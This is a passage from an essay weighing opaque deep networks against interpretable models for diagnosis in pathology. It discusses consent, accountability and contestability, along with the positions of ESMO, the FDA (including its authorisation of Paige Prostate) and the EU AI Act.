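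Abstention is a good substitute for readable reasons when the aim is to warn that a particular answer is doubtful, but it is less good at catching confident mistakes. A network that has learned to recognise a hospital's tint may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, even on a slide that closely resembles its training data. Conformal prediction also works with any model that produces a score, including a logistic regression on 12 nuclear features, so a hospital can have both abstention and readable reasons. The existence of TRUECAM is therefore not a reason to choose the opaque model.

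Human review is the last safeguard, and the other safeguards often depend on it. But the review is not fully independent of the program, since pathology experts who saw a program's estimate shifted their own about halfway towards it. A hospital can protect the pathologist's judgement by showing the program's answer only after the pathologist has read the slide, but then the program saves little time.

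### Consent, responsibility and the right to object

Some critics would object to an opaque model even if it were more accurate and had good safeguards. Véliz and colleagues imagine a patient whose doctor consults an opaque algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth a longer life, but neither the patient nor the doctor can find out whether it does. Véliz and colleagues think this could undermine informed consent. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, see a related conflict. If AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional duty to follow verdicts they can't explain to the patient.

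Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem in such cases is the lack of choice. An algorithm that ranks several treatments and lists their risks leaves the decision to the patient, even if nobody can follow the ranking. The doctor must be able to explain the treatments but not how the algorithm ranked them.

This problem is less acute for a program that only diagnoses than for one that recommends treatment, but value judgements can enter a diagnosis too. Véliz and colleagues warn that a diagnostic algorithm may encode views about what counts as healthy. NIFTP, a thyroid tumour that doctors no longer call a carcinoma, is a clear example. A program trained on diagnoses from before the change would still call these tumours cancer. So would an interpretable model trained on the same labels, and its formula wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judgement comes from the labels. A maker has to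 disclose the training data to protect patients from outdated labels, and it can do this for either kind of model.

The reasons an interpretable model provides may also mean little to patients. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Few patients would learn anything from hearing that the average solidity of their nuclei is 0.88. They are more likely to want to know how often the model is wrong, whether a pathologist agrees and what would happen if they waited.

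Another worry is that nobody can fairly hold a doctor responsible for following a program the doctor couldn't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors can't fully explain how MRI scanners work either, yet they know enough to be accountable for using them. This comparison applies well to pathologists who know a program's error rates and typical failures, but poorly to those who have received only a heatmap and marketing material.

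Rudin is more concerned that a company can profit from selling an opaque model without being responsible for the quality of each prediction, which gives it less reason to be careful. An interpretable model would make errors easier to trace, but a contract or law that made the company pay for its model's errors would also give it a reason to be careful.

Innani and colleagues use "contestability" to mean the ability of pathologists and patients to inspect, challenge, override or appeal a model's output. Pathology has an advantage here over many other uses of AI. Another pathologist can read the same slide without the program, so a patient can contest a diagnosis even if nobody can contest the network's reasoning. A prognosis is harder to contest, because a second pathologist cannot see from the slide whether the patient will relapse within five years. An opaque model used to decide who receives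 chemotherapy therefore needs better justification than one used to locate a tumour.

Readable reasons do help a pathologist who has relevant information that the program wasn't given. Rudin notes that users of an opaque model can't tell how much an additional fact should change its result. Radiotherapy, for instance, can enlarge the nuclei of healthy cells. In the invented single-cell formula, an extra 25 square micrometres of nuclear area adds 1.0 to the score through the area term. A pathologist who suspects that earlier radiotherapy caused the enlargement can subtract that amount and see whether the diagnosis changes. With a deep network, the pathologist doesn't know whether nuclear size affected the result, and can only accept the answer or set it aside.

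### What authorities ask for

No major authority requires a pathology program to be interpretable. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its guidance in November 2025, after a panel of 37 experts had gone through four rounds of consultation. ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* says that it responds to a lack of advice on how to validate such tools and use them safely. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* divides them into classes:

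| Class | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A | Measures an established biomarker, as a pathologist would |
| B | Estimates a known biomarker indirectly, to select patients for the proper test |
| C1 | Provides a new biomarker that predicts the course of the disease |
| C2 | Provides a new biomarker that predicts the effect of a treatment |

The panel considered a sound reference diagnosis ("ground truth"), performance and generalisability essential for all classes of program. It recommended fairness and, according to Innani and colleagues, explainability, but did not consider them essential. Class A programs need at least a study of how well they agree with the established method.

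The ranking makes most sense for classes A and B, where a laboratory can check the program against another test. Class C has no established measurement for comparison, so a wrong result is harder to notice. Innani and colleagues would ask for stronger evidence of explainability in high-risk tasks, such as predicting the response to treatment, than for outputs that a person can inspect directly, such as outlines of nuclei.

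The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long accepted opaque models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the agency had cleared or approved used them. It warns against making explanations compulsory, because companies would then attach post hoc explanations to the same opaque models.

In September 2021, Paige Prostate, a deep network for detecting cancer in prostate biopsies, became the first AI program for pathology that the FDA authorised. In the study described in the FDA's announcement, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without, once with the program's help and once unaided. With help, they detected cancer on individual slides 7.3% more often on average, and they read benign slides no less accurately. If the 7.3% means percentage points, the average pathologist detected cancer on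 about 12 more of the 171 slides with cancer.

The FDA acknowledged that the study did not examine the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsies. The result is therefore good evidence for greater accuracy but little evidence for the third premise, that accuracy benefits patients. The authorisation also requires pathologists to read the slide before the program marks the spot it rates most suspicious. The program does not explain its choice, but a pathologist can look at the spot and decide whether the cells there are cancer, which may be enough explanation for detection.

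The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, which covers most diagnostic software. The makers of high-risk systems must give users enough information to interpret the output and use it properly, including the system's accuracy and known limitations. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee, override and stop it, and stays aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A deep network with good documentation could meet these requirements. The Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to a list of other uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not to medical devices.

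The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Neither the Act nor the FDA's authorisation of Paige Prostate included anything like Rudin's reporting rule. A company can therefore sell an opaque model in the EU or the US without testing an interpretable one on the same slides.
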